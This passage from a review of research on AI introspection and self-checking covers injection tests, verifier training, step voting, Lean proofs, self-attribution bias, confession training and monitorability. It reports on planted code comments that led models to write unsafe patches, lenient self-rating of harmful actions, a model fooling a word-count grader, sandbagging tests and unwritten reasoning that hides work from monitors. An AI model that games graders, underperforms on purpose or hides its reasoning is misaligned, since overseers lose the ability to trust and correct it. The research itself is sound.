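Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue more broadly in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the usual injection test can't show whether a model detects that someone changed its hidden states or only that its state is unusual, because both are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without any injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the usual test, but both often reported these prompts as injections. When the models could choose a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama still performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

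Singh and colleagues also doubt that passing such a test would be enough to show introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state became unusually large could detect many injections, but few people would call it introspection. In the strong sense of the word, they say, introspection requires the network to represent its own states as states. Evidence for this would include a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model uses in later computation, for example to become more cautious.

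Pearson-Vogel and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that random noise of the same size barely changed their model's answers, so the model wasn't responding to just any disturbance. They accept that their results don't establish the strong kind of introspection and claim only that the model can report an intervention. For checking work, the source of a disturbance may not matter much, because an agent that reliably flagged unusual processing would be useful even if it couldn't distinguish a strange prompt from an injection, provided that its mistakes made its processing unusual.

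In the most recent review, *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models, found the results "fairly messy", and concluded that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. The models most likely to be capable of introspection belong to companies that don't give outsiders access to their hidden states, so Shiller puts the burden of proof on researchers inside those companies.

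### Training models to detect injections

The low detection rates might reflect a lack of training on the task. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report injected concepts, using 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Also named the concept |
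| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

This test produced no false alarms on the uninjected trials. The results show that a network can learn to report accurately on its hidden states, including the content that untrained models usually get wrong. Singh and colleagues point out that training may add a mechanism for this one task, so the results don't settle the dispute about untrained models.

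How the ability generalises supports that concern. The trained Gemma model detected at least 89% of vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as those in its training, even if the researchers had calculated them differently. It detected only 1% of the vectors from a method that produced quite different directions. Rivera and Africa conclude that the model had learned to recognise a particular family of directions rather than abnormal processing in general. A model trained this way would probably miss a mistake that changed its hidden states in a different direction.

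Being able to report an injection didn't help the models resist it either, much as probe alarms often failed to lead to successful repairs. The researchers injected vectors designed to produce a particular wrong answer to factual questions. The Gemma model gave that answer 14.1% of the time before training and 39.6% after, partly because untrained models often produced garbled text under strong injections, while trained models stayed fluent.

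The training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on grade-school maths from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying 90% of the training change kept detection at its full level, but accuracy recovered only to 33.2%. An agent that gained a good error detector through this kind of training could also make many more errors.

### From one injected concept to a long run

When an agent misreads an invoice, nobody has injected a vector into its network. Its hidden states at that step may look just like those of a correct reading, in which case there is nothing unusual to report. Or they may contain signs of doubt, since probes can often detect errors that aren't apparent from a model's output. None of the injection experiments tests whether a model can report those signs, because none involves a mistake that the model made by itself.

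A few studies do examine ordinary processing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to the text. The result was negative. Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and others the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people with randomly generated preferences. In a separate conversation, the model reported how much weight it gave to each factor, and its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights it used. Practice in reporting raised the correlation to 0.74. But the model had learned these stable preferences from thousands of examples, so the reports don't show that it can recall what happened at one step of one run.

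There is even less evidence on length. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models struggled to predict their own behaviour on tasks that required reasoning over long outputs, such as writing a story. The models, which are now old, made these predictions before starting the work. Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma model detected between 84% and 93% of injections, whether they were at the first, middle or last token, but the prompts were short.

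Lederman and Mahowald discovered an effect of prompt length by accident. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that models have direct access to their own states, because at some layers the models reported injections in themselves much more often than in another model. But the prompt about the other model was longer. When they asked Qwen3-235B about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate fell to a similar level. They concluded that length had caused the gap and lost confidence in their argument. A shorter prompt about another model brought back some of the difference, but not enough to restore their confidence.

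Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the opposite in one case, where filler text raised accuracy from 68% to 84%. However, the filler was part of the message that received the injection, so adding it also increased the number of disturbed tokens. Neither comparison involved a long reasoning trace, let alone thousands of steps. Lederman and Mahowald turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured a single word.

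Better training also won't let an agent introspect on a step that has left its context window, because the software normally drops the stored internal results for old text along with the text itself. If step 3 is no longer in the context at step 119, the agent can still consult its notes about that step.

A more direct test could use a long task with many documents, some of them hard to read. Researchers would use repeated runs or a probe to find the passages the network was uncertain about as it read them, then ask the agent about those passages 10, 50 and 200 steps later. A second model would answer the same questions from the transcript alone. If the agent did better, it would probably be using information from its own processing, and the results at each delay would show how long that information remained available.

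## Trained self-checkers and external checkers on long runs

Models often miss errors in their own work. Developers can try to improve checking by prompting the model differently, training it to judge its work, splitting the task into small steps, or using a program to decide what is correct. These approaches differ in how soon they catch an error and in which errors they can't catch.

### Checklists and wrappers

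The simplest approach is to tell the model to check its work. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B stop every three steps and go through a checklist that covered consistency, assumptions and direction, among other things. The checklist did not beat ordinary prompting on any of the six kinds of task, which ranged from competition maths and financial questions to household planning and software bugs. Huang audited 100 reflections and found that 90 were stock statements that there were no issues. Reflection changed one answer in 60 Qwen runs and none in 60 Llama runs, and the extra text caused a quarter of Llama's runs to be cut off.

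Checking the finished answer in a separate step did not help much either. Huang tried nine versions, including some that ran code and one that used a different model as the checker, and concluded that the models accepted wrong answers in at least 76% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret. It may be the share of accepted answers that were wrong. If so, it would be about 80% for a checker that accepted everything, because average accuracy was about 20%. The figure also counts partly correct answers as wrong, and it is 87% even for a version that supposedly had access to the true answers.

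The number of revisions is clearer evidence. Depending on the version and model, the checks led to a revision on only 9 to 118 of 300 problems, although most answers were wrong. In most setups, 11% to 16% of the revised answers were right.

Huang's own system, ReFlect, handles errors in ordinary code. A program identifies the type of problem, sends it to one of seven tools, and in some cases rejects badly formed output and has the model try again. Average accuracy rose by 7 to 29 percentage points across six models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 27% to 56%. In household planning, where a program tracked the simulated house and checked whether each action was possible, success rose from under 5% to between 34% and 49%. On questions about scientific papers, where no tool addressed the main difficulty, the system made as many answers worse as better.

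Much of the gain came from programs that already contained knowledge of the task, rather than from the model getting better at checking. On maths problems, code often calculated the answer. For software bugs, the reported rise from 0% to over 80% measures only whether the patches were well formed, not whether they fixed the bug.

### Finding the first bad thought

A model may also fail to correct an error because it can't find it in a long, continuous trace. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) propose a method called Thought-ICS in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. The method has the model write one thought at a time, such as a calculation or deduction, and labels each one. If a check rejects the answer, the model picks out the first bad thought. The software then deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains.

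The researchers tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on maths, science and common-sense questions. When an oracle that knew the true answers decided which solutions needed correction, the method gained 20–40%. Models with separated thoughts restarted from a point before the first error in about 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when the reasoning was continuous. Restarts from an error-free point were two to four times as likely to succeed as other restarts. These rates are approximate, because three other models located the first errors and all three agreed only 51% of the time.

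Without the oracle, the model had to judge its own answers, and the method did more harm than good. The researchers tried a single verdict and several ways of combining nine verdicts.

| Rule for flagging an answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single verdict rejects it | 68.3% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine verdicts rejects it | 94.6% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
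| Most of nine reject it | 70.2% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine reject it | 34.7% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

A stricter rule reduced false alarms but missed more errors. Under every rule, the share of right answers spoiled was larger than the share of wrong answers fixed.

The researchers improved the results by having the software restore the original answer if the model rejected an answer but couldn't find a bad thought, or if it used up its attempts. Among the remaining cases, in which the model accepted its final answer, the method fixed 6.4% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.5% of right ones. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a net gain of 3.9%. But the definitions suggest that these are shares of different groups, in which case the net effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with. By the break-even rule for reviews, the method would then help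 only if the model starts below about 72% accuracy. At 50%, it would gain about two percentage points.

With this safeguard, Thought-ICS still beat two older self-correction methods on seven of the eight models. Samanta and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works because the model actually corrects itself or because it gets another, more organised attempt.

Structured prompts can produce larger relative gains. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) report that successful self-corrections tripled when 8-billion-parameter models had to plan, monitor and evaluate their work explicitly. But tripling a low rate may still leave most errors uncorrected, and a count of successful corrections doesn't include the right answers that the model changes to wrong ones.

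### Rewarding a model for admitting errors

Training can make a model better at checking its own work, but only if the reward is well designed. In Yu and colleagues' small multiplication models, reinforcement learning reduced false alarms but caused the models to miss more wrong steps. If a model is also rewarded for the work it approves, training favors approving everything.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check the mathematical proofs it wrote in ordinary language. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They trained the verifier first and then used it to teach the model to check its own work.

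Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier had to list the problems in each proof and predict the score. Its reward was

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A verifier that approved every proof would therefore earn nothing on the fatally flawed ones. But a verifier could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced those ratings, so they are not an independent measure of the improvement.

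The proof writer then had to produce a proof and a review of it. If both were in the right format, its reward was

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the proof writer gives itself, and m is the rating of the writer's review, from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest possible reward for each combination of s and s′, which is the reward when m = 1.

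| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's score for itself | Maximum reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

For any given proof, an accurate review scores higher than a false claim of success. Writing a bad proof and admitting it is still a poor strategy, because the proof counts about three times as much as the review. The best strategy is to find and fix errors before submitting the proof.

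The verifier is the weak point, because the reward is only as reliable as its scores. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers stopped using human labels. The software generated many reviews of each proof, then further reviews to check whether the reported errors were real. A proof counted as correct if no reported error was confirmed. A flawed proof would therefore enter the training data labelled as correct if every review missed its error, which could reinforce the tendency to miss such errors. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

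For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times, and used the reviews to write better versions. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 reviews. If each review had an independent 10% chance of catching an error, the error would get past all 64 only about 0.1% of the time, but more reviews wouldn't help if the model couldn't recognise the error.

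The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the final proofs, so these results are stronger evidence than the verifier's own scores. When the system didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified real flaws in its proof. A model can therefore learn to judge difficult work it has written itself.

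Training a checker for agents in the same way is harder. A reader can judge a competition proof from the problem and the text alone, and the model wrote each attempt within 128,000 tokens. An expert judging the accounts run would need the invoices, bank records and tool output, and would have to trace the consequences of each step. Expert labels would therefore take much longer to produce. A verifier trained only on the finished report could reward a report that is consistent but based on the wrong invoice.

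### Voting on every step

Developers can make each step so small that repeated attempts usually agree on the right answer, instead of improving the checker. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

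The MAKER system made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, for each attempt at a move. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to reply with the next move and the new position. The software repeated the call until one reply had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error.

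Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, and that all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. If the replies are independent, the right one wins by k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 0.1% per reply, a run that accepted the first reply each time would contain over 1,000 wrong moves on average. Requiring a two-vote lead gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a three-vote lead raises this to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only a slightly larger lead.

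Voting can also catch errors in time, by removing a wrong move before it enters the record. Each call includes only the current position, so earlier mistakes can't make later ones more likely through self-conditioning. The method works even if the model can't recognise an error, as long as right replies are more common than wrong ones.

But that condition has to hold at every step. If the model gives the right reply 40% of the time and the same wrong reply the other 60%, voting until one reply leads by three votes selects the right one only 23% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead lowers this to less than 2%.

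*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the version with 16 pieces per side, which takes 288 moves, 96% of the time. It never solved the version with 15, which takes 255 moves, so length alone can't explain the failure. The model was almost always right on most steps but consistently wrong on a few.

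LEAD gives the model a little more context when its first replies disagree. The model works out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the current step is decided by a vote on what these sequences imply. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to reconsider. With GPT-5.2, LEAD solved the 15-piece version every time. With o4-mini, it raised success on the 13-piece version from 0% to 76%. But if the first replies all agree, LEAD accepts them without looking ahead, so it can still miss a unanimous mistake. Different models tended to struggle with different steps, so mixing models could help.

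MAKER and LEAD suit tasks where the strategy is known, each step depends only on a short description of the current position, and software can compare replies exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi, but they chose it to test whether models can follow instructions over many steps. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the system also had to work out how to divide the task.

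Office work only partly meets these conditions. An agent could read the invoice several times and take the most common reading, which would probably catch a random slip at step 3. But if the scan were so blurred that most readings produced the wrong figure of $84,200, the agent would still accept it. Later decisions may also depend on emails and documents that don't fit into a short description.

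### Verification at the end of an agent's run

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested checking on more open-ended work. Its agent researches topics on the web, edits files and produces documents such as slide decks. The agent divides each request into up to six subtasks and combines the results. A verification step compares the combined result with the original request, and if it finds a defect, the agent tries to repair that part and checks again.

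An agent using the model GLM-5.2 attempted 104 everyday tasks and checked its own results. Of these, 95 passed its check the first time, and six more passed after the agent repaired them. The benchmark's separate judge gave only 58 results a perfect score, so at least 43 of the 101 that passed the agent's check didn't fully meet the benchmark's criteria. The average score was 0.821 out of 1, and five results scored zero. The judge was also a language model, so its scores could be wrong too, but it had a detailed list of scoring points for each task.

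In the paper's main example, a user asked for changes to a slide deck about the meanings of flowers. The agent collected the text and images, but a file error stopped it from editing the deck. The check detected that the deck was missing, and the repair step produced it. This kind of check does well here because a missing file is easy to detect from the request and the output. Detecting a false statement in an otherwise complete deck is harder, because the checker needs evidence that the statement is wrong.

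Zheng and colleagues also ran the agent without one or both of its main components.

| Version | Average score | Perfect scores | Zero scores | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither component | 0.771 | 52 | 9 | 27.6 minutes |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 54 | 3 | 38.1 minutes |
| Verification only | 0.804 | 51 | 2 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 58 | 5 | 53.6 minutes |

The version with only verification scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the version with neither component and took only two minutes longer, but some of that gain is probably random variation between runs. The agent attempted repairs on just 3.9% of tasks, or about four. Four repairs could raise the average by at most 3.8 points, and only if each turned a zero into a perfect score. The verification version also had seven fewer zeros, which is more than four repairs can explain.

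The check also comes at the end, which works for slide decks but is too late for payments. Running it before a payment would fix the timing, but the checker would still need to compare the amount with the invoice.

### How Lean checks long proofs

In mathematics, a program can check work that is far too long for any person or model to review reliably. In the programming language Lean, people can write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small core program then checks that every inference follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and what Lean has already accepted. It applies the same rules however plausible a step sounds and however long the proof is.

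In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's account of the project. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, after a reviewer had found a serious gap in an earlier version. People had expected translating the proof into Lean to take years, but the agents finished in 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines of code.

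Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. Its developers, DAPLab (2026), describe a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could choose an unproved statement, work on it separately and submit a proof. Once Lean accepted the proof, other agents could use the result without reading the proof.

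This arrangement makes length much less of a problem. Lean checks each theorem before anything can safely depend on it, so a failed attempt takes time but does not put a hidden error into the final proof. The final version used 29,511 theorems, and if each had even a 0.1% chance of an undetected error, about 30 would be wrong on average. Checked work also stays useful when the attempt that produced it fails. About 7% of the final proof, not counting routine generated code, came from the failed early attempts.

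The agents still had to check work that Lean couldn't judge. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that before work started on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, and that they caught several false statements early. On the third day, for example, one agent pointed out that another had made a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions. The second agent checked the objection, agreed and abandoned its approach. These checks saved time, and Lean prevented any mistakes they missed from making the proof invalid.

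Other misjudgements were harmless for the same reason. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important part of the proof, but they finished it that evening.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a result about all whole numbers but accidentally writes a condition that no number satisfies. Lean may accept a very short proof, because any claim about every member of an empty set is true, but that proof wouldn't establish the intended result.

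In a Lean community (2025) discussion of an earlier project, a developer explained that checking the critical statements by hand was an important part of the human supervision. For the Fermat proof, people wrote only the one-line goal, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Readers don't need to check whether all 29,511 intermediate theorems match what the agents intended, because the proof is sound as long as those theorems are true and the final theorem follows from them.

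Other goals are much harder to check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to some 15,000 pages, in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. To state the theorem in Lean, someone has to define several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in one of these definitions could change what the theorem says even if every step of the proof is valid. The amount that people have to check therefore depends more on the length of the goal and its definitions than on the length of the proof.

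The checker can also contain a mistake. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates a bug that made Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. A second checker with separately written code reduces this risk because it is less likely to contain the same bug. Anthropic checked the Fermat proof with Lean and two external checkers. It also confirmed that the proof contained no unproved placeholders and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

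Most agent work has no equivalent of Lean, but parts of it do. In the accounts run, a program could block any payment that doesn't match the amount on the purchase order. It would stop the $84,200 payment at step 120 however convincing the agent's reasoning was. If it also ran whenever the agent recorded an invoice, it could flag the wrong figure at step 3. As with Lean, someone has to choose the right rule. If the agent had created the purchase order from the same misread invoice, the two amounts would match and the payment would go through.

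## Tests of models as their own safety monitors

Lean and a purchase-order rule apply a standard set by someone outside the model. When a model monitors its own run for harm, it also sets the standard. This matters little for the misread invoice, because the model would agree that $84,200 was wrong if it reread the document. It matters more if an agent emails a confidential contract to an outside party because it judges this acceptable. The record of the run is accurate, so rereading it reveals no error, and the same model will probably judge the email the same way again.

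An agent that pursues a goal its developer never intended also has a reason to approve its own harmful actions. A false belief can lead an agent to approve them even if it has no bad aim. Claude Mythos 5, for example, persuaded itself that a real attack was part of a simulation. A self-check that started from the same belief would probably have approved the attack.

Catch rates measured on ordinary errors can therefore be misleading. Suppose a self-monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions that result from slips, but only 10% of those that result from bad judgement. A developer who tests it only on slips will expect it to miss 10% of harmful actions. If 80% of the harmful actions in real use come from bad judgement, the monitor will miss about 74% of them all.

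### The same action, rated as the model's own

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. They compared three formats. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a fresh context. In the previous-turn format, it appeared in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in one reply. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and every model showed the bias in at least some settings.

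One test used SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software. The models wrote patches and rated how likely each was to be correct, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the turn in which it wrote them and 0.92 in the next turn. The bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones.

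An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a checker that reads code without running it, and few checkers in other studies score nearly as well. The drop might differ in size on tasks where the model starts with a lower score.

In a second security test, the researchers planted comments that looked like instructions from the code's maintainers and led the models to write unsafe patches, such as ones that would let an attacker slip commands into a database. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted comment. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as its own work. That ratio doesn't show how often the model approved the patches when they didn't appear as its own. Because the set contained no safe patches, the result also can't show whether the model became worse at telling safe from unsafe code or just more willing to approve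 any patch.

Some individual ratings changed completely. In one simulation, an AI assistant that handled a company's email was going to be replaced and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 rated some of these disclosures 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when they appeared as its own actions. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

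Telling a model who had written a patch had little effect on its rating. In fresh contexts, a model's average rating usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The patch's place in the conversation mattered more. Similarly, in the planted-error experiments of Chen and colleagues, the place of a false claim in the transcript mattered more than a warning about errors.

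Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the security of its own code did not consistently reduce the bias either. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning traces. The researchers suggest this is because longer traces make the conversation look less like one the model would have produced itself.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

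Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of good and bad actions, because they can label the set once and reuse it for every new model. Other models or people produced those actions, so the test is off-policy. The monitor may do well on it and still rate its own actions too leniently.

In the patch test, Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in formats that presented them as Claude's own. That comparison changes the monitor as well as the author, but the researchers also paired many models with one another, and inflated ratings were concentrated in cases where a model rated its own patches.

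The bias toward leniency can reverse when models judge text they didn't write. In an off-policy test on the harmfulness of essays, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when an essay was presented as their own. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. The paper also states that lenient shifts were more common than harsh ones on essays, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. But the bias toward leniency did appear in a set of 200 prepared scenarios about phishing emails, malware pop-ups and similar situations, none of which the models had produced.

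Suppose a developer finds that patches rated below 6 nearly always fail, and sets the software to block them. If the model rates its own failing patches two points higher than it rated the test patches, one that deserves a 5 will get a 7 and go through. To choose the threshold properly, the developer has to let the model write the patches, run them to see which ones work, and then look at the ratings. This is practical for code with good tests but much harder for serious misconduct, which is rare and has to be labeled by people. Khullar and colleagues could study such actions only to a limited extent.

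The software can avoid the bias simply by copying the proposed action and the relevant record into a new context and asking for the rating there. At step 119 of the accounts run, it would give a fresh copy of the model the payment request, the invoice and the purchase order, and ask whether they match.

In a fresh context, the work no longer appears to be the reviewer's own, but the reviewer still has the same training, gaps in knowledge and standards for harm as the agent. A planted instruction that misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer if it is in the record. The software also has to choose what to copy into the new context. The reviewer can't find the error if the software leaves out the invoice, but copying the whole run produces a very long transcript, in which models miss dangerous actions more often.

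Khullar and colleagues studied short exchanges. They did not study runs with many turns or runs in which a summary has replaced the earlier text. The bias could grow as the model's own work fills more of the context, or shrink once a summary replaces that work.

### Rewarding a model for admitting misconduct

If a model is lenient towards its own actions, training might make it more candid. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one such training method. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and constraints that its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

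A separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. The rewards for the confession and the answer do not affect each other, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for honesty. DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, combined the two in a single reward.

In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to be the easier strategy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking earns more on average. If a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This should be easy, because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated, and the judge only has to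 check that line.

The argument assumes that the model can tell that it cheated. It also assumes that lies are harder to make convincing than admissions, which may be less true if the model is more capable and the judge is weak.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and deception. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that exact counts were hard to ensure. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, it reported that the letter did not meet the word limits.

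Averaged across the tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of its misconduct that it hid or overlooked is higher. That share would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model on the sentence-counting tasks and deliberately used a weak judge to grade both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, so the judge graded them less accurately. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. This supports the argument about incentives, at least for a kind of cheating that the model can easily describe.

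Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer, improved round of training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training changed little, because the model rarely confessed falsely even before it. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective rather than that it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, to see whether it would answer badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures to confess that the researchers inspected, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit, which might be the most important part for an investigator.

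### What confessions miss, and when they arrive

OpenAI found that nearly all the misses came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. The method therefore works best on deliberate shortcuts, which can easily be missed by checks for ordinary errors. It works worst on mistakes like the misread invoice, because the accounts agent would list "pay the invoiced amount" among its objectives and honestly report that it had done so.

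Barak and colleagues add that a confession has a fixed structure, so it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, while a free-form reasoning trace can reveal unexpected problems. In a preliminary comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the trace, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not misconduct and not something the confessions were designed to report.

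The researchers suggest that a confessing model might be better than an outside monitor at reporting reasoning that was never written down, because it has the same weights as the model that acted and can draw on the stored internal results of the original run. They haven't tested this, but they propose comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. In the injection experiments, the models' ability to report on earlier internal states was weak and depended heavily on the prompt, which is a reason for caution.

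A confession also answers a follow-up question about the model's own earlier turn, the same format that produced lenient ratings in the work of Khullar and colleagues. Honesty training might overcome this leniency, but neither group measured that. The proposed comparison would also show whether confession-trained models judge themselves more leniently than they judge others.

Timing is a more basic limit. Barak and colleagues describe confessions as inherently retrospective, reporting misconduct rather than preventing it. In the accounts run, a confession after step 200 would come 80 steps after the payment, too late to stop the transfer. It could still help the company recover the money, find similar cases and retrain the model.

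A developer could ask for a confession earlier, for example by having the software pause the agent before every payment. But OpenAI tested reports on a model's latest answer, not on an unfinished run of 119 steps. If an admission of doubt blocked the payment, the confession would also affect the task, which the training was meant to prevent. It is not known whether models would stay as candid under those conditions.

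### Reasoning that leaves no text

Self-ratings, second-model reviews and monitors of the reasoning trace all depend on the text of the run. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitoring arrangement as one frontier model reading another's actions and the reasoning behind them. The monitor has less to read when the other model needs to write less reasoning.

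By late 2026, models could solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI tested this by giving them maths problems and not letting them write any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes or less. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

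Ordinary progress in training is part of the cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found that models reason better without writing out their steps when the base model, the network before post-training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The first stage of training is mainly meant to lower perplexity, so developers get more unwritten reasoning whether or not they want it. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover compiles evidence for the same link and asks all frontier developers to publish their figures.

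The OpenAI researchers found that some changes to the network's design have a similar effect. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Such a network can carry out more steps in sequence before it writes the next token.

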